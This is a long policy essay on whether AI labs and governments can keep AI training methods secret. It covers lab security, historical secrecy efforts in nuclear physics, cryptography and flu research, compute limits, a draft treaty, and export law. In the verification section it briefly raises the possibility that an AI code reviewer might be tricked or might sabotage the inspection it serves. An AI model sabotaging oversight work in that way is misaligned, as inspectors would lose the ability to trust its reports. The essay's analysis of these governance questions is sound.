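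It is impossible to tell whether his prediction about leaks came true, because a successful theft might leave no public record. One of the techniques he wanted to protect was reinforcement learning, but the Chinese lab DeepSeek had published GRPO, the leading public algorithm for it, four months before he wrote.

Aschenbrenner's reasons for thinking secrecy was possible have held up better. Thousands of people at the labs had access to important secrets, but he guessed that only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He also pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could reveal it in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging, but those firms commonly use noncompetes, which California labs can't enforce, and don't sell the public a product that shows what their methods can do.

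He also explained why labs might protect too little. If security slows a lab's research by 10%, the lab bears the whole delay, while the country gets much of the benefit of keeping a secret from a foreign rival. A company racing against other American companies would therefore choose less security than its government would want. This argument doesn't depend on his estimate of the American lead, and is a better case for government involvement than his forecast of imminent disaster.

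### What labs undertake to protect in 2026

Labs have long recognised in principle that their research needs protection as well as their models. Anthropic's early position statement, *Frontier Model Security*, called on labs and governments to protect models, their weights "and the research that feeds into them". The company's recent public commitments are more specific about models than about methods.

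In February 2026 Anthropic listed seven candidates for ambitious security projects. One was to identify its "most valuable algorithmic IP" and find a way to give it extra protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that by April the company had chosen two others. One tests how its work would function under extreme security, and the other checks that a model's output came from a particular set of weights.

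In its October roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to harden its systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." The public version includes no separate goal for keeping training methods secret. The company redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to protect sensitive intellectual property, so it may have such a goal that it hasn't made public. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, which is a sensible way to coordinate a company but doesn't limit access to those who need to know.

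Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. This could catch an employee who was collecting methods from several teams. But it would also put records of those teams' work in one place, making them a more attractive target for theft.

Anthropic's experience with isolated networks is the closest thing to evidence on how much the higher levels would burden a lab. In May the company doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built trial environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to soon isolate some systems that run finished models, which would mainly protect weights. Anthropic hasn't published the productivity figures, and they would leave out part of the burden because the company gave physical controls lower priority.

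*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale for securing weights, but its examples suggest that they sometimes fail at basic security. In March 2026 Anthropic revealed information about its Mythos Preview model through a badly configured website system, and later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. RAND's definition of an insight includes the software built around a model, so Anthropic lost some design know-how without being attacked. The essay suggests that companies list their proprietary algorithms as well as their models and consider extra security for both, which implies that some may not have such a list.

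OpenAI's published safety framework requires extra security during development for models that reach, or that the company expects to reach, its highest risk category. This requirement also depends on how dangerous the model is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperate against distillation, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026), but this protects their models' capabilities rather than their training methods.

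### Delaying a leak and preventing one

A lab can't undo the leak of a training method the way it can change a stolen password. Security also doesn't stop rivals from finding the same method themselves. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, observes that a capability tends to get cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Even perfect secrecy inside one lab would therefore only delay others from reproducing its capabilities.

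For many insights, delaying a leak protects a lab as well as permanent secrecy would. Suppose a method halves the compute needed for training and everyone else's methods improve threefold a year. By the earlier formula, the others catch up in 7.6 months. If the method leaks after three months, it saves a rival the remaining 4.6 months. If stricter security delays the leak for a year, rivals have already caught up and gain nothing from it. A method that cuts compute tenfold would save a rival about 22 months if it leaked after three months, and still about 13 if it leaked after a year.

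If that security slows the lab by Aschenbrenner's 10%, the lab loses 1.2 months of its own progress over the year. For the twofold method, this is worthwhile if a leak after three months was otherwise certain, since the lab gives up 1.2 months to deny its rival 4.6. If the chance of a leak was only 10%, the expected loss from leaving the method unprotected is less than half a month, well below the 1.2 months lost to security. The break-even chance is about 26%. If methods improve sixfold a year, it rises to about 73%, because the method would have become outdated sooner.

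The same rules protect all of a lab's methods, so a lab with several valuable secrets could justify the rules at a lower risk of theft, though overlap between methods makes a second stolen insight worth less than the first. The calculation needs a rate of theft and an estimate of how much each security level slows research, and the RAND study has neither. A high feasibility score doesn't establish a 26% chance of a leak. Labs could estimate the slowdown by giving similar teams different rules and comparing their progress, but the theft rate will stay uncertain as long as the best thieves go unnoticed.

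## Earlier attempts to restrict scientific ideas

Nobody outside the AI labs knows how many of their methods have leaked or what the leaks were worth. Historians know more about leaks in nuclear physics, because archives have opened and investigators eventually identified several of the spies. Governments have also tried to restrict cryptography and influenza research done outside their own laboratories.

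### The physicists' pact of 1939

At the end of 1938, scientists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Whether this could power a bomb depended partly on how many new neutrons each fission released. If each fission releases ν neutrons and a fraction f of them split another nucleus, the number of fissions multiplies by ν × f at each step. The reaction grows only if ν × f is above 1. The true value of ν is about 2.5, so more than 40% of the neutrons must split another nucleus. The information to be kept secret was therefore the value of ν, which a few well-equipped laboratories could measure for themselves.

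Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to keep research on nuclear fission from Germany. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs his campaign from letters and interviews. In February 1939 Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing, and said he would cable if they agreed to. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group reported that fission releases neutrons.

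Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia University. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay their papers. Szilard's friends then proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had found a result first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and so did the American groups that Szilard's circle approached.

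In April, Joliot refused to withhold his group's results. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and feared losing credit and funding if others published first. A mistaken American press release had also made it look as though the news was already out. His group then published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, which was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Physicists at Columbia released their papers too, since they saw little point in withholding results that a rival would publish.

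The war made secrecy acceptable to scientists. In mid-1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee of scientists, who decided which to hold back. Authors could expect withheld papers to be published later with their original date. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, calls the voluntary scheme very successful. The scheme was still nominally running in 1945, although by then most of the physicists who might have written such papers were doing war work.

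One withheld American measurement showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured the absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German officials knew purer graphite might work but judged it too expensive, so the effect of withholding the figure is uncertain.

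The committee was also too late to stop a letter published in June 1940 that described the first step in making plutonium. The scientists who wrote it hadn't seen the connection with fission. Withholding papers also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped discussing fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

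### What Soviet spies obtained

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, compartmentalized most of its work. In *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, Alex Wellerstein concludes that this kept the project secret from the Axis powers and largely from Congress, but not from the Soviet Union.

The most valuable secret was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the design, with a sketch and measurements, in June 1945, a month before the first test. Ted Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, supplied the design separately, which helped convince the Soviets that it was genuine.

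The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Historians can only estimate how much time its spies saved, because there was no Soviet programme without spies to compare it with. David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, so they saved two to three years. Michael Gordin doubts that they saved much time at all, because Soviet scientists repeated so many of the calculations and experiments, but he agrees that the stolen material removed a great deal of uncertainty.

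Some of the information that helped the Soviet bomb program was public. The Smyth Report, released days after the bombing of Hiroshima, disclosed that both uranium and plutonium had worked in bombs, so the Soviets could concentrate on plutonium without pursuing uranium equally fast.

### Whether weapons knowledge can be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that bomb design depends partly on tacit knowledge. If countries stopped designing weapons for perhaps two generations, that knowledge could disappear, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of what had been lost.

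The early history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the idea that knowing a bomb's design is not enough to build one quickly. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including secretaries. The technical staff reached about 3,000 within three years. Britain tried to copy the Nagasaki bomb with the help of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but the work took five years, longer than the original project, and produced a different design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master implosion.

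These programmes also had to make their own uranium or plutonium, so the dates don't show how long design took. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could use American uranium and plutonium instead of making its own, and it had access to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no successful test until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures are weak evidence of how difficult copying is.

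MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. A new designer reportedly took five years to become useful, and one interviewee had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up. Many interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress hands-on experience, but colleagues who favoured a ban didn't deny that such experience was important.

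The best counterevidence is the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore began in 1964. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible implosion design in under three years, though nobody built it. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India seem to have succeeded, but North Korea's, in 2006, fell far short of its planned yield. Missing skill therefore seems to make a bomb slower and more expensive to develop, but to be a weak barrier to a determined state with enough plutonium.

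Nonproliferation has relied mainly on keeping states from getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making either material requires large, costly plants, and international inspectors can measure and account for both materials. Secrecy has probably helped most when it protected the means of making them. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium.

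### "Born secret" and the *Progressive*

A government normally classifies information that it owns or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further by covering all data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel, unless officials released it. The U.S. government interprets the act to mean that such an idea is secret from the moment someone has it, even if that person is a private citizen working from public sources. This rule, known as "born secret," remains in force.

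The Act also ended nuclear collaboration with Britain, which then repeated much of the Los Alamos work. By 1952 more than 1,000 people, not counting industrial staff, were working on British weapons.

The rule faced its main court test in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced together the principle of the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. In March a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing his article. While the case continued, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bombs, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case.

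The injunction had lasted six months. The lawsuit drew attention to Morland's article and, as MacKenzie notes, effectively confirmed some of the guesses in it. No appeal court ruled on whether the born secret rule was constitutional.

### Public research on codes

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition from civilian researchers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. A toy version works like this:

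1. They publicly choose a prime number, 11, and a base, 2.
2. Alice secretly picks 3, calculates 2³ = 8 and sends 8. Bob secretly picks 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5.
3. Alice calculates 5³ = 125, and Bob calculates 8⁴ = 4,096. Both numbers leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so 4 is their shared key.

An eavesdropper sees 11, 2, 8 and 5. With a prime hundreds of digits long, finding the key from the transmitted numbers took an impractical amount of computing by any method known at the time.

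The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had already discovered this method in secret in 1974. It had found the related RSA cipher in 1973, four years before researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published it. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, but others published the same ideas within two to four years of its discoveries. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes how the NSA later honoured Diffie for his work.

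The NSA had reason to worry about publication, because a paper that revealed a weakness in a code machine could do damage for decades. Some American code machines still in use around 1980 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing equipment to last until 2030.

The first attempts at restraint were clumsy. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society in 1977, warning that talks at a coming symposium might break arms export law. The talks went ahead, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support. (The agency's director denied having tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own.)

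In 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, under threat of two years in prison. It withdrew the order about two months later, after protests. Well-known cases like this one are not typical, because inventors seldom fight secrecy orders publicly. In recent years more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time, most of them on inventions the government funded.

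A group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then proposed a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send the agency their papers when they submitted them to journals. The agency would suggest changes, which authors were free to ignore. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached a settlement with both authors. Wallerstein points out that the field had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA understood the subject because it worked with it every day. The figures don't show how many researchers never sent their papers, and the agency feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

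### Encryption software and the Bernstein case

Export controls on encryption lasted longer. The US government classed it as a munition, and its rules covered technical data as well as devices. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that officials had applied such rules to talks at open scientific meetings in the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience.

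For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export only encryption products with weak keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using computers he already had access to. The rules had less effect on the ideas behind encryption, which anyone could read about. The rules exempted printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a book, which people abroad could scan.

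Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a district court ruled in 1997 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. In May 1999 an appeal court agreed by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression protected by the First Amendment.

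The court weakened that victory in September 1999 by withdrawing the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the government announced new rules before the rehearing, and in January 2000 it allowed an exemption for publicly available encryption source code.

Commercial needs added to the pressure from the lawsuit. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American software companies complained of losing sales to foreign competitors. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the NSA, which had been delaying civilian cryptography, began helping with it in the mid-1990s.

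The export controls delayed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, and some of the harm came much later. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys the controls had allowed for export, which let attackers make a modern browser use one.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed between people. Fouchier's team introduced three mutations, then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times. As few as five mutations were enough for the virus to spread through the air, so the key result could be written on one line.

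In December a US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the mutations and the details of the methods, but it could not require them to. Officials hoped to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, but no government had a system for deciding who did. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta.

At the end of March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. The journals published both within three months. Flu researchers had voluntarily paused this type of experiment, expecting the pause to last 60 days. It lasted a year and also delayed work meant to help health officials recognise dangerous strains.

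The American government later moved its controls to the stage before experiments began. From 2014 to 2017 it paused funding for new experiments expected to make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. Withholding money from an experiment is easier than suppressing a result that reviewers, editors and conference audiences have already seen.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The earlier fields differ from AI in ways that affect which restrictions could work.

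| | Atomic bombs, 1940s | Cryptography, about 1980 | H5N1 research, 2011 | AI training methods, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial value | Low for weapons, possible for power | Low but rising | Low | Very high |
| Practitioners | A few groups in 1939, thousands by 1945 | A few dozen outside government | Specialist virus laboratories | Tens of thousands |
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Virus samples and secure laboratories | Advanced chips |
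| Testing an idea | A full test needs years of fuel production | Paper or an ordinary computer | Weeks of animal experiments | Hours on a small model, months on a large one |

A voluntary pact to withhold research is easiest to keep when few groups can make the discovery. If ten labs each had a 95% chance of keeping a pact, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would keep it would be only about 60%. DeepSeek, a leading developer, already publishes methods that American labs keep secret, so an AI pact would begin with a major developer publishing openly, as Joliot did. The pact that held in 1940 covered only one country's journals, and it held during a world war.

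The number of papers would not by itself rule out a review scheme like the NSA's. A dozen reviewers, each spending a working day per paper, could get through the 1,428 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2019 in about six months. Recognising the important ones would be harder. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on GRPO reported modest gains on mathematics problems, and a reviewer would probably have let it through, much as the editors did with the 1940 letter on the first step to plutonium.

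Commercial incentives can both support secrecy and undermine it. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, and AI companies already pay researchers generously to work in secret. But those companies also want to sell products that show what their methods can do. Encryption controls became much harder to maintain once banks and software companies depended on the technology, and AI has far more customers than encryption had in 1999.

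A leaked AI method is more useful than a leaked bomb design because it is easier to test. The Soviets valued a second spy because they couldn't test the design until they had plutonium. An AI lab can test a stolen technique on a small model within days, although a method that helps only in large training runs would be harder to judge. Quick experiments also help people build practical skill and rediscover each other's ideas. GCHQ's lead of two to four years would be very long in AI.

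Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, since both are scarce and hard to make. The Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has said that four is enough for a weapon, so decades of better design have not greatly reduced the amount needed. But the compute needed for a given AI ability falls at least threefold a year by the usual estimates, and a threefold annual fall compounds to about 59,000-fold over a decade. An AI regime that copied the nuclear one by controlling only the material, here chips, would have to keep lowering its limits, at a rate that depended on the methods it left uncontrolled.

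## Proposals to restrict AI research and whether they could be enforced

A limit on training compute is a fixed number, and better methods let developers do more with it each year. Suppose governments forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP and never change the limit. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year, here the year the limit takes effect. After t years, the largest legal run has an effective compute of:

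10^24 × g^t

If methods improve threefold a year (g = 3), the limit allows 81 times as much effective compute after four years. If they improve sixfold, it allows 1,296 times as much.

A limit would probably erode more slowly than those rates imply. Researchers measured them while labs were training larger models every year, and some methods help mainly in large runs, which the limit would forbid.

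Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that inspectors would also have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips as training became more efficient. Suppose they start with every cluster of more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used in AI. If efficiency tripled each year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after two and a half years, or after a year and a half if efficiency grew sixfold each year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure this is possible, and think it would be wrong to try.

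Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Regulators could lower the limit every year to offset steady gains, but they might get no warning of a jump. An approach to AI that needed little compute would make the limit irrelevant.

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that efficiency gains also help the developers in the lead. One result of these gains, the access effect, is that more people can reach a given ability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips became cheaper and methods improved. Another, the performance effect, is that everyone can build a better model for the same money. A rich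 developer therefore tends to reach each new ability first, and could use its lead to prepare defences, such as fixing software flaws before others have models capable of exploiting them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

That conclusion supports monitoring the leading developers more than a fixed limit. A limit would stop them from building the stronger models needed for defence, while the access effect would continue to spread capabilities below the limit. Defence may also fail where attacking is easier. For instance, defenders with a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may need to prepare moratoria on specific areas of research for such cases.

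### A draft treaty that covers research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced these limits:

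- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Clusters of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in declared and monitored buildings.

Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore do small training runs, but forbidden ones would take too long to be practical.

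The highest limit is already eroding. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, a run of 10^24 FLOP is now equivalent to one of 9 × 10^24 with V3's methods, so the treaty would allow a model better than V3. Scher and colleagues expected this erosion, and Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

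- Methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute needed to build it.
- Ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise evade the limits.
- Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
- Faster or more efficient chip designs.

Under one proposal, an international body would decide which AI research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting banned work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

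The words "significantly" and "dramatically" could create a loophole. Most individual refinements to the transformer save less than a factor of two, and a researcher could argue that a 1.2-fold saving is neither significant nor dramatic, but ten independent savings of that size multiply to about sixfold. Scher and colleagues seem aware of this problem, because they write in their notes on the article that the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. That rule would apply to far more people, including engineers who only want to reduce electricity costs.

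The exemption for particular uses is also hard to apply. DeepSeek introduced GRPO, now the standard public algorithm for training reasoning models, in a paper about solving mathematics problems.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, with a channel for reporting incidents. Letting each other's inspectors into their laboratories would be a much larger step.

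### Rules for chips, weights or papers alone

Most proposals are narrower than this treaty, and each leaves some routes open.

| What governments restrict | What they could prevent | What could continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Large training runs | Better methods that need fewer chips |
| Model weights | Copying and running a finished model | Training a similar model, or distilling one through paid access |
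| Publication of methods | Learning a method from a paper | Hiring, theft, reconstruction and independent rediscovery |
| Research itself | Discovery of new methods | Use of known methods, and secret research |

Past progress in AI supports the case for chip controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that AI has improved more through simple methods that use a lot of compute than through clever hand-built designs. Limiting chips should also slow the discovery of new methods, although how much depends on how many chips researchers need to test their ideas.

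Restricting publication keeps a method from other people but lets its owner continue improving. This might satisfy someone mainly worried about terrorists getting hold of AI, but not someone who fears that the leading lab will lose control of its own model. Similarly, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a US government project that races to build advanced AI while limiting its spread, and rates the risk of misuse as low but the risk of losing control as high.

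### What American law already covers

The main US export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, apply to "technology", which includes know-how for developing or making a product. They treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A lab in San Francisco could therefore need a licence to explain a controlled method to a foreign engineer on its own staff, unless the engineer is a permanent resident.

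A lab needs a licence to share a private training method in this way only if the Commerce Department has put the technology on its control list, restricted the recipient or the intended use, or told the lab in writing that it needs one.

The department's order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, dated 12 June 2026, was a letter of this last kind. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm's account of the order, it covered even the company's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. The order lasted 18 days:

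- On 26 June the department lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.
- On 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models entirely, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

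Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). The government could presumably write a similar letter about a training method just as quickly. Enforcing it would be harder than getting Anthropic to turn off a model, because the company couldn't make a foreign employee forget a method, and an order against discussing it would be difficult to monitor.

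The episode left unsettled whether an AI company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt, a question raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The answer would affect methods as well as models, because a model that writes training code for a customer abroad may be passing on technology that the company's engineers would need a licence to explain.

Export regulations exempt published information, which includes anything freely available online, in a library or at an open conference. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. Universities rely on this second exemption to let foreign students work in their laboratories. A frontier lab can generally take a secret method outside the regulations by publishing it. Export law therefore gives the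 government little power over methods that companies want to give away, though it has some over methods they already want to keep secret.

A law against publishing AI research would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts presume that an order stopping publication in advance is unconstitutional, and the government has to meet a heavy burden to justify one. In 1971 the Supreme Court found that the government hadn't met that burden for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The *Progressive* case, on bomb designs, and the *Bernstein* case, on computer code, both ended without a binding ruling on whether the government could restrict publication. A treaty wouldn't remove the problem, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties can't override constitutional protections.

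The US government has more freedom to regulate what people do than what they publish. It could probably forbid certain experiments on large clusters, attach conditions to grants, or require secrecy from people who accept security clearances. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries begin with restrictions on publication and funding. In the United States, publication would be about the hardest place to start. Funding would be easier, but the government doesn't pay for most frontier research, so withholding grants would mainly affect universities.

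Scher and colleagues also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which allows secrecy orders like the one on George Davida's encryption device. The act applies only to patent applications, and a lab that wants to keep a training method secret has no reason to file one, so the act would cover few training methods.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban some exports completely. Examples in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, and of some advanced chip designs. Companies would need permission to export technologies on a separate restricted list.

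According to AsiaOne, the rules would apply when a company installs a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. They would also exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. This exemption covers the methods DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have described in their reports, which are probably the Chinese methods that have helped foreign labs most.

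The controls may still cover new releases. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that a company might need a licence to release a restricted technology for the first time. If so, Chinese companies couldn't avoid the controls just by publishing, as American companies generally can with US controls. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, so the effect depends on how officials define the 23 items.

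Companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft came out, and the public had until 15 November to comment. Reuters reported in July that the officials had also talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

The two countries' rules are a poor basis for a halt because each government is trying to keep technology from foreigners, and neither country's rules stop its own companies from discovering more.

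### How inspectors might find forbidden research

Governments that banned some research would want evidence that others were complying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help. It covers three kinds of offender: a state running a secret programme, a known AI company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups who continue the banned research.

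| Target | Measures | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, interviews, search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, checks before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what models write |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Security for algorithms, limits on models that can do AI research |

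Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would do most to expose secret projects. He proposes rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone in an authoritarian country would need more than money, so he also suggests asylum for informants and their families.

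Some of the other measures have discouraging histories. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no country has ever done so. American intelligence agencies give their staff lie detector tests, although scientists haven't established that the tests work for screening. Scher would treat even a weak signal as a reason to investigate further.

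For known companies, he prefers automated checks. An AI system would read all the code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the company had handed over all its code and that nobody could trick the AI reviewer. They would also have to trust the reviewer, which might do the job badly or even try to sabotage the review.

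A review of large training runs could catch research that happened elsewhere:

1. A secret group discovers a better training method on a small hidden cluster.
2. To build a powerful model with it, the group needs a large cluster, and inspectors already monitor nearly all of those.
3. The group has to submit its training code before using one.
4. Reviewers compare the code with known methods. An unfamiliar one is evidence that somebody has been doing forbidden research.

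The check fails if the group has a large enough cluster of its own. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult problem. By the draft treaty's estimates, intelligence agencies would easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They might miss one with 1,000, and anything below 100 would be quite hard to locate. A site with 1,000 H100s running at half their top speed would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

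Inspectors could also track people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. To get the total, they counted 2,708 contributors listed in six companies' model reports and allowed for companies that don't publish such lists. Their estimate looks low beside the 20,900 people in Zeki Data's 2026 study, though Zeki may have used a broader definition. Governments that already vet far more people for security clearances could interview 20,000 a year. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

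### How far a ban would slow research

If most researchers obeyed a ban, they wouldn't need to be monitored. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because companies would withdraw funding and employees would want to avoid prison. He describes the estimate as informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

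How long a compute limit would last depends heavily on the guess. Suppose methods now improve threefold a year, and the exponent of that growth is proportional to research effort. With 10% of the effort, the yearly gain would be 3^0.1, or about 1.12-fold. After four years, the limit would allow 1.6 times as much effective compute as at the start, instead of 81 times.

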